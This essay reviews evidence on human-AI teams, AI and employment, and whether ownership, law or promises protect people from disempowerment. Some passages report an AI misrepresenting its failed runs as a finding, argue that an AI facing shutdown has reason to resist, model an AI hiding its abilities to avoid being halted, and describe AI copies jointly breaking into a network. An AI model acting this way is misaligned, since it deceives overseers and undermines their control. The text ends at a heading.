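*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. On average, teams of humans and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that shortfall would be about 2 points.

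The average combined two opposite results. Teams did better than either partner alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. If this pattern holds, adding a person will worsen the results on more tasks as AI overtakes people on more of them.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which writes text and makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, found partly through earlier reviews of AI in fields such as medicine, software engineering and education. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, teams scored 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, or 0.20 below when the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results.

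The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people have become more of a hindrance, because the margins of error overlap and the experiments covered different tasks. Nor is −0.35 a direct measure of what people add, because where people were better than the AI, a team could do worse than the person alone and still do better than the AI alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Because the researchers accepted only published, peer-reviewed work, many of the AI models were probably well behind the best available by October 2026.

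Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues regard this result as an idea to test. They looked at many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. If the result holds up, it might mean that people should stop second-guessing the AI's answers and do the parts it does badly.

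The researchers also used AI agents in their own study to search for papers, screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extract the numbers. The researchers designed the process and checked 30 papers at each of three stages. A model from another company repeated samples of the work. Its screening decisions matched the originals 90 per cent of the time, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check, so nobody knows how much those checks improved the result.

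### Why a contest between doctors and AI can't settle the matter

Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors that decides step by step what to ask a patient and which tests to order, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Better than a Doctor*, reports that general physicians got 22 per cent right without reference materials and 36 per cent with them. On emergency cases, the system got 80 per cent right and the physicians got 47 per cent. These results compare the system with physicians but do not test the two working together.

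These results show a large difference in capability, at least between this system and generalists working alone. The study didn't include the specialists or teams of doctors who usually handle cases this hard, and it didn't report how physicians would do if they used the system.

The scores for the difficult cases are consistent with almost any result for a team. Suppose a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis and must choose between it and her own. If she is right about every case the AI misses and always chooses correctly, the team scores 100 per cent. If she always chooses the wrong diagnosis when the two differ, the team is right only on the cases that both would have got right alone, which could be as few as 19 per cent. Compared with the AI alone, she could raise the score by up to 17 percentage points or lower it by up to 64.

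Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study could measure what the doctor adds if the hospital recorded the AI's own diagnosis in each case, without acting on it, and later compared it with the diagnosis the doctor and the AI reached together.

### Work that AI could not finish alone

The best recent evidence that people still add something comes from Epoch AI, which has tested whether AI can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It attempted each task once, without human help.

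In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

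Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82 per cent. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a firm that let an AI decide whether its employees still added anything might dismiss them too early.

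Epoch did not test teams either. But its employees can do these tasks to the required standard and the AI can't, so a person who corrected or redid the AI's work would clearly improve the result. Chess and many of the pooled experiments involve a well-defined problem with a measurable answer, whereas Epoch's tasks include deciding which problem to work on and noticing when a result makes no sense. The models did better at Epoch's well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that needed broader judgement. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) similarly describes the newest AI as close to matching human experts on most intellectual computer work but still far behind people in important parts of many tasks.

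Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them, so its finding that AI failed every task applies only to the tasks that remained. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch also wrote the standards and judged the work itself, and a research group's tasks are not typical of most jobs.

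The need for a person can end abruptly even if AI improves gradually. If an AI's reports meet 82 per cent of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the faults, and that remains true until the reports reliably meet all of them. A firm might therefore see little change in how much it needs its researchers until shortly before it stops needing them for that task. But different tasks would reach this point at different times. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no single achievement in an AI laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. People would then have time to move to the remaining tasks, as the chess players moved to choosing between programs, but we can't infer from this how long those tasks would last.

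### What people add besides accuracy

All these tests measure the quality of the work, but an employer may want a person for other reasons. If the accountant signs a false tax return, she can lose her licence. That accountability can be worth paying for even if she never finds a mistake. But its value depends on rules about who is responsible, and those rules could change. The software's maker or an insurer could agree to pay for errors instead. And if she can't tell whether the return is right, her signature lets the tax office punish her for errors but doesn't make the return more reliable.

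People also know things about what they want that an AI has to find out. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its own style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers, who knew better what her colleagues wanted, made a clean and simple one. This advantage may not last, because an AI can ask questions and learn from the answers. In Project Deal, each agent learned enough from a short interview to trade on its owner's behalf.

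Consent is different, because predicting what someone wants doesn't give anyone her permission. An AI might predict with 99 per cent accuracy that a patient would agree to an operation, but the surgeon would still have to ask her. If she refused a treatment that would have worked, an experiment that measured only survival would count her choice as a negative contribution. Her consent remains just as important as AI improves, but it gives her no power over a hospital that is free to operate without it. It also doesn't give her a job, since patients aren't paid to make decisions about their own bodies.

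## What the use of AI and the labour market show so far

Experiments can show whether a person improves on what an AI does alone, but not whether firms will keep paying that person. Payroll records and official statistics show what employers have done. By late 2026, American firms were hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, and workers' share of the country's income was at a record low. It isn't clear that AI caused either change.

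### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could do the tasks involved.

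Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4 per cent, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If each set of jobs had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89 and the other 110, so the exposed set would have 19 per cent fewer. A year earlier this gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

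The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more of them. The change is easy to miss because graduates don't know about jobs that were never advertised and, unlike dismissed workers, have no colleagues who might protest. Pay in the exposed jobs also hardly changed, so there was little sign of the falling wages that would slow automation somewhat by making workers cheaper to employ.

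How people used AI also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts requests to the AI model Claude into those that hand over a task and those in which a person works on it with the AI. Young people's employment had fallen where handing over tasks was more common. Where working together was common, it had not fallen in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 had grown slightly faster. One possible reason is that AI has learned what textbooks and manuals contain, which is most of what a beginner knows, but not what people learn from years of practice.

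The index is weak evidence of how far firms delegate whole tasks. It covers one company's AI, and a request to write a report counts as handing over the task even if someone rewrites the report afterwards. Widespread use does not imply delegation either. According to surveys, close to half of American workers had adopted generative AI by 2025, but many may have used it only for small parts of their jobs.

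Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Rising interest rates are one rival explanation, but the same researchers' *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that they do not explain why beginners suffered most, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Among firms with records going back to 2018, young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this difference to about 9 points, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work left 8 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps something other than AI was hurting graduates. But graduates' jobs are also the ones that language models do best, so adjusting for education may remove part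 of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such effect in official survey data. It compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Summer is the best time to look because most graduates start searching for work then, and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

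Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's. In the ADP data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. The firms in the ADP sample are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The evidence suggests that AI may have changed which jobs young people can get, but does not show that it has left many of them without work.

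### More code than software

Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and two studies from 2026 measured its effect on programmers' output. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the firm later undid no larger a share of them than before. In the other study, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either.

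A likely explanation is that writing code was only one step between an idea and a product. Someone still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and persuade customers to use it. If people remain the slow part, their work on those steps becomes more valuable, as in Korinek and Suh's model when machines can do only some tasks. But the extra code may also have gone into improving existing products, or there may have been little demand for more software. In either case, the shortfall in releases would be weak evidence of how much firms still needed people.

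These figures also show why it is risky to judge AI's independence by how much it produces. A firm could report that AI wrote nine-tenths of its code and still be unable to release any software without its staff.

### A record-low labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share of American businesses outside farming at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that, by another measure, pay and benefits fell below half of the country's income, and that 2026 was on course to be the first full year since 1929 with a share below half.

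The two figures differ because they count different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government and non-profit organisations, and it adds an estimate of self-employed people's labour income by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees. Autor and Kausik's figure of 58.4 per cent for 2019 uses another definition. Comparing figures from different series can therefore show a fall that did not happen.

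Most of the fall in the Bureau's own series came before generative AI, so AI can explain at most the last few points. The share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, dated the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that the recent gains in productivity predated AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

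In the year to the third quarter of 2026, average hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. Profit per unit of output at companies outside finance grew much faster, by 18.7 per cent, while labour costs per unit fell slightly. This pattern resembles a very mild form of relative disempowerment, but it may not last, and figures for single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau first estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, then raised this to 4.9 per cent when better data arrived.

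The record low in the labour share, like any fall in it, is weak evidence that the economy depends less on workers. It is better evidence of who gets the gains from growth, and perhaps of workers' bargaining power.

### What AI still needs people to do

No official statistic measures AI's independence from people, but hours of work give a rough idea of how much people still do. Those hours did not fall in American businesses outside farming as AI spread. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they were 0.2 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and output was 2.6 per cent higher.

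Factories are a better test of whether AI's own supply chain still needs human work, because AI depends on machines and electrical equipment that it cannot yet make alone. American manufacturers produced 0.8 per cent more than a year earlier and used 0.9 per cent more hours of work. Since the end of 2019, their output per hour has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year. It should have grown much faster if robots had been replacing factory workers on a large scale. In durable goods, which include machinery and electronics, output rose by 3.3 per cent and hours by 1.9 per cent, so growth there still required more human work. These figures cover only the United States, while the supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries. A chip factory can also be highly automated without much changing the average for all manufacturing.

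An average measure of automation can hide an AI's dependence on people for essential work. Suppose an AI needs five kinds of work to keep running and would eventually stop without any one of them. If machines could fully do four of the five, an index that averaged them would put automation at 80 per cent, but the AI would still eventually stop if people left. Once machines could also do the fifth, the index would rise by only 20 points, but the AI would no longer need people to keep running.

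A useful measure would therefore show what would fail if people stopped working, and how soon. The things most likely to fail would do so at very different times.

| Human work | What happens if it stops | Where it belongs in a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing power supplies | Data centres lose power, perhaps within days or weeks | Independence in the short run |
| Making chips and spare parts | Computing shrinks over several years as equipment wears out | Independence in the long run |
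| Building data centres | Existing ones keep running but capacity stops growing | Growth, not survival |
| AI research | Existing models keep running but stop improving | Growth, and an early warning |

The table leaves out robotics because robots are a way to replace the human work it lists. If robots could repair a damaged transformer or maintain the equipment in a chip factory without human help, both the short-run and the long-run figures could rise. A measure should therefore track how often robots complete such jobs in ordinary working conditions, not how well they perform in demonstrations.

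AI that could do AI research on its own might soon design the robots and factories that would make AI systems independent of people. Automating research would do little by itself to make them independent, because the systems already in use would keep working even if every human researcher resigned. Epoch AI's tests suggest that the leading models can't yet do research on their own, although the tasks came from Epoch's work rather than an AI company's.

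AI could thus depend on people for many years and then stop depending on them quickly. Statistics that counted only workers would give little warning of this. Companies might hire more technicians while building the last machines needed to replace them, just as American farmers kept more horses in 1915 than in 1900. The same statistics could also mislead in the other direction. If employment fell because there were fewer jobs for junior programmers, AI would seem to depend less on people, even if no machine could yet repair a power line.

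### What people hand over in conversation

People can also keep their jobs but lose influence by letting an AI decide what they believe or do. *Who's in Charge?* searched 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of this. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, defined a person as disempowered in a situation if she held false beliefs about it, made value judgements that were not really her own, or acted against her values. Losing a skill did not count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has GPS.

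Since a conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A more capable model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion. A conversation could be rated severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion or the user let it make decisions in many parts of her life.

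Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, which the researchers consider a low estimate for a popular one. The other two were rarer, though each appeared more than once in every 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

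The researchers found signs that some users had already been harmed, having adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent partners or relatives messages written by the AI, then regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may not go back and tell it.

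The rates of potential harm are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. To check the AI's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations, giving 350 ratings. The AI's rating matched the person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time, though being within one level is not a demanding test on a four-level scale. The 50 conversations also included extra severe cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the AI wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. If it wrongly flagged just one in 2,000, about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent would be mistakes. The rates could also be too low, because the first model wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the relevant conversations in a separate test.

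To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was spread over several months. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The people who gave feedback may also have changed. For example, as AI makes fewer simple mistakes, users may complain about them less, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the feedback.

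Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with the potential for distortion more often than to others, except when they had already acted on the advice and regretted it. A company that trained its AI only to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither encouraged nor clearly discouraged such behaviour.

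The researchers argue for a link to whole societies, through competition that favours people who let AI judge for them, but they did not measure it. They also argue that small distortions could build up in one person's life, because each decision shapes the situation in which she makes the next. One pattern in the data suggests how this could reach the public. In about 50 cases, users had Claude write entire news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, and asked for text that would escape AI detectors. They supplied instructions and source material but did not revise the drafts. These cases are far too few to show an effect on public opinion.

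A low rate of distortion would not prove that people were keeping their influence either. As the researchers point out, a prisoner can understand his situation perfectly and act on his own values within it. Similarly, the people in a society could be well informed and still have no say in what its institutions did. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen with or without much distortion.

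### Measuring influence

Several groups now publish regular figures on AI and work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), for instance, describes a dashboard that tracks monthly employment by age and exposure to AI. The dashboard helps detect changes in demand for workers, but it doesn't measure whether people can influence what firms and governments do.

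The indicators that others have proposed come closer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting the major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, but if a manager signs whatever an AI recommends, the decision would be counted as human. Drago and Laine would watch how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. This would show when governments have a reason to ignore their citizens, but some might keep listening, as Norway's did after it found oil.

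An index of influence would have to distinguish between people getting what they want and having a say in it. If an AI plans a city's budget and 80 per cent of residents approve, they have influence only if the budget would change when they changed their minds. Researchers could look for this by following cases in which public opinion shifted and checking whether decisions later moved in the same direction. They would also have to check whether the AI or its owner had caused the shift. Even a good score would describe only disputes that had already arisen. A government might follow public opinion on parks and rubbish collection for years, then ignore it the first time voters tried to limit the AI systems that provided its revenue.

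Employment can't stand in for such an index. Enslaved people have worked all their lives without any political rights, while retired people in democracies vote in large numbers. A country could therefore have full employment after its people had lost their influence, or mass unemployment while they still had it.

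## Whether ownership, law and binding promises can replace usefulness

Most retired people no longer do paid work, and many live well on pensions, rent or shares. Their example is the best reply to the argument that people will suffer once AI can replace them. People wouldn't have to be useful if they owned the machines, had rights that courts enforced, or could vote for a government that looked after them.

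Ownership, law and binding promises already protect millions of people, but in an economy that still depends on human work. Workers who pay for today's pensions expect to need pensions themselves, so they have a personal reason to keep the system going. An AI will never be a retired human, and the owner of a large AI company may never need a basic income, so they may not have the same reason to keep supporting people who do.

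### Living on what people own

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing. If everyone owned an equal share of computing, people could lose their wages and still become far richer. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues against relying on ownership, but accepts that this outcome is possible and may be close to the best one for humans.

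Ownership protects people only if they own the right things. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly failed to share in the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Someone today whose savings are a house and shares in firms that AI will ruin is in a similar position. Shareholders in AI companies are better placed than the aristocrats were, because they own part of the source of the new wealth.

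Even her share of the economy may shrink. Suppose AI companies earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. She spends 3 percentage points of that return and reinvests the rest, while another owner, perhaps a company run by AI, reinvests everything. After 30 years her wealth has grown 111-fold and the other owner's 237-fold. If they started with equal wealth, she now has less than half as much as the other owner, and after a century she has about 8 per cent as much. Nobody has broken a law or taken anything from her, but she has been disempowered relative to the other owner. Her disempowerment would become absolute only if the price of something she needed, such as land, rose faster than her income.

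Duvenaud expects something like this. He thinks people could enjoy luxury apartments and cheap services for a long time, until the machine economy grew enough to make land or power scarce. By then the human owners would not produce anything or decide how the economy ran. Others might consider it criminally decadent for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings, and might stop respecting their property. He admits he has no conclusive argument for this, and that people might go on collecting a small income forever.

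### Payments from the state

People who own no capital would need public payments. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a 1 per cent tax would raise ten times the entire income of the old economy. The payments would be easy to afford, but the people who controlled the money might not want to make them. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, owners support a coup once taxes cost them more than repression would.

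Duvenaud also worries that payments would turn recipients against one another. Suppose a million people share a fixed budget of $50 billion, or $50,000 each. If the government stops paying a fifth of them, the rest get $62,500 each. In today's economy, by contrast, a neighbour who earns more usually takes nothing from anyone else and pays more tax. Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds competing for food and thinks the government would end up judging which ways of life deserved support. A rule that everyone gets the same amount would remove much of this conflict. Duvenaud concedes that recipients would also share an interest in making the total larger.

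Voting could protect such a rule, but Duvenaud doubts that voters would get what they asked for. He expects every politician to promise to protect jobs from AI, but to have no workable way of doing it because of competition with other countries. He points out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. That comparison fits military AI better than a basic income, since elections often decide taxes and pensions.

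### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AI systems' values and more about whether they obey the law. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner needs low prices and protection from theft, even if the locals don't share her values or want her skills. If the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

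Hanson's argument depends on the same law protecting the property of robots and humans. Robots would presumably need property law to deal with one another, and if they seized human pensions, each might wonder whether its own property was safe. But a legal system can take one group's property and still protect everyone else's. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish origin and made them surrender everything they owned. Foreign merchants couldn't recover what they had lent to the victims and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. This partly supports Hanson, because the seizures harmed people who were not their targets, but the Inquisition continued despite that harm.

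Property law also does not stop a law-abiding AI from outbidding people for farmland, so a pensioner with secure savings could still go hungry. Hanson's retirees would be much safer if they owned land and energy as well as money.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask what would give an AI a reason to keep the peace. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals are only a 40 per cent match with the owner's, the owner would prefer an AI with an 80 per cent match, and so has a reason to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to resist.

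Salib and Goldstein illustrate the danger with a game. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had by leaving each other alone.

A treaty between humans and AI systems would not help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue the attacker. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing time. Attacking would mean giving up all later trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, then 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack.

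The result depends on patience more than the paper acknowledges. According to the paper, if the parties cared less about later trades than earlier ones, this would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But with the paper's numbers, if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking is worth more. Trading is the better choice only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one trade to the next. That is plausible if the parties trade every day, since it amounts to valuing next year at about 80 per cent of this year.

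Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. If the trades were worth 10,000 in total, a side would do better by choosing peace as long as it thought the other was more than one-sixth likely to do the same. If they were worth 5,001, each side would have to be almost certain that the other would choose peace.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other. In both cases, each side had something the other wanted.

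The main limit of Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that it excludes AI systems so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans", since giving those systems rights would not change what they did. For less powerful systems, Salib and Goldstein rely, like Smith, on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, and they accept his exception for an AI that is short of energy.

Foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, but few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is because such taxes would destroy the benefits of trading with them. If they are right, this incentive gives little protection to people who have nothing left to trade.

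Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it grow rich. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to those rights. The law might require an AI to report how it used its computing power, and might forbid it from improving itself without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. An AI that owns property has something to lose if it breaks these rules, unlike one that already expects its owner to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, because a huge population of copies could upset the balance.

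They favour granting the rights too early rather than too late, partly because this would show that humans intended to cooperate. If granting them turned out to be a mistake, they expect people to unite and override those rights after AI systems had done something frightening. That is a reasonable expectation after a failed attack, but it is much less reassuring about a gradual loss of influence, which might never include a frightening event.

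Courts would also have to know which AI to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a household assistant that tries to improve an internet connection by making seventeen copies of itself and recruiting several other companies' models. Together the AIs break into a defence contractor's network, and nobody can say which one was responsible. Their paper, *How to Count AIs*, proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. The company could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so every contract or payment would be traceable to its owners. Fines would reduce the money and computing power available to the AI systems running it, which would give them a reason to obey the law.

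This arrangement combines rights for AI with human ownership, which may make it easier to accept than letting an AI own property. But it does not settle how much the owners would receive. Arbel and colleagues expect each corporation to pursue its AI managers' goals, and those managers might prefer buying more computing power to paying dividends. If corporations that paid out less grew faster, competition would favour them. American law may move towards some form of AI personhood anyway. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks AI personhood could develop by analogy with the rights of business corporations.

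### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

An AI that still needs people could promise to treat them well after it stops needing them. But by the time the promise mattered, the AI might be strong enough to break it.

Suppose people now get 60 a year and an AI gets 40. A more capable version would produce 1,000 a year, and the AI promises people 100 of it, which would leave both sides better off. But people expect that the new version will be able to leave them with only 30, so they stop its development and keep their 60. Both sides miss the gain because neither can make the promise believable.

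Mohseni takes this idea from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who used it to help explain wars. A country that is losing ground to a rival can't rely on the rival to keep today's terms, so it may prefer to fight now. In Mohseni's version, people can halt AI development after the first of two periods. He proves that if the AI could bind itself in advance to giving people a particular share, they would halt only when halting was the better choice.

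He also worked through an example in which AI becomes fifty times as capable and people would lose 80 per cent of what they had before AI if there were a breakdown in the second period. He varied how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI didn't care about people at all, people made a wasteful halt in 65 per cent of cases. At an alignment of 0.8 this rose to 86 per cent, because a kinder AI gave people a better deal in the first period, which left them with more to lose. The wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment passed about 0.995.

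The terms of a promise depend on bargaining power, so people are likely to get better terms if they obtain it early. In the invented example, people who can still stop the AI might hold out for 150, but once the new version exists, they may have to accept 30. An early promise must still bind an AI that could later become clever enough to get round it.

People also have to know when to use their power to halt AI. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it cares about people. His model assumes that humanity can decide to halt as a single party. But one country might refuse because it expected to gain from being ahead, which would make the power to halt much less valuable to everyone.

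### Who controls the chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that AI needs and can get from only one supplier or one united group. Advanced chips are the usual example, and many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of the most advanced chips in an emergency. An AI planning an attack would risk losing something it badly needed, while people could keep using ordinary computers. Such a system wouldn't have to work perfectly to deter an attack.

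Control of chips gives leverage to whoever has it, which may be a very small group. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can each supply an input, competition drives each group's payoff down to what it would get if negotiations failed, even if the AI could produce nothing without that input. For example, two towns that could each run the same power station would undercut each other, but they could demand much more if they bargained together.

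In one of his examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite stays above its pre-AI living standard without any AI alignment until the AI's independence, θ, passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The average for the whole population at θ = 0.5 is 0.73, which would hide the difference between the two groups.

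The size of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions about the two groups. He gave the elite more than twice the bargaining power of everyone else, and assumed that in a conflict the elite would lose 20 per cent of its old payoff and the others would lose 80 per cent of theirs. If the others had the same bargaining power as the elite and would lose the same share in a conflict, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The example shows how much unequal bargaining positions could matter, but not that control of chips would produce them. Being easy to replace is one reason most people might have less bargaining power.

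A government could control the chokepoint on behalf of everyone. Citizens would then be protected from the AI only to the extent that they controlled the government. The experience of oil states suggests that this control depends heavily on the institutions a country had before the oil money arrived.

### An AI representative for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues suggested giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a later essay from the same group, supports the idea but argues that it probably wouldn't be enough. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford much better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are still human, and she can sometimes outwit them. She would have much less chance if her cheap model had to argue against the most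 powerful one available. The company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while the representatives of a million people would have many different goals. The essay concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

Anthropic's trading experiment supports the concern about unequal models. The stronger model got better prices, and the employees with the weaker one didn't notice.

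One reader of the essay proposed that the government should give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs should represent them in a parliament as large as the population, debating under fixed rules. People's circumstances would still be unequal even if their models were not. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the same model did much worse when it stood to lose from delay. A tenant who must find a flat this week would therefore still bargain badly against a landlord who could wait, even if they used identical AI.

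Another reader replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than people do. Coordination is the most promising use for such representatives. If the agents of every tenant in a city negotiated together, landlords could no longer play one tenant off against another. The tenants would become one united group instead of many competing ones, which is what Mohseni's result requires. But even perfect coordination gives people leverage only while they have something to withhold.

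### Who enforces the protection

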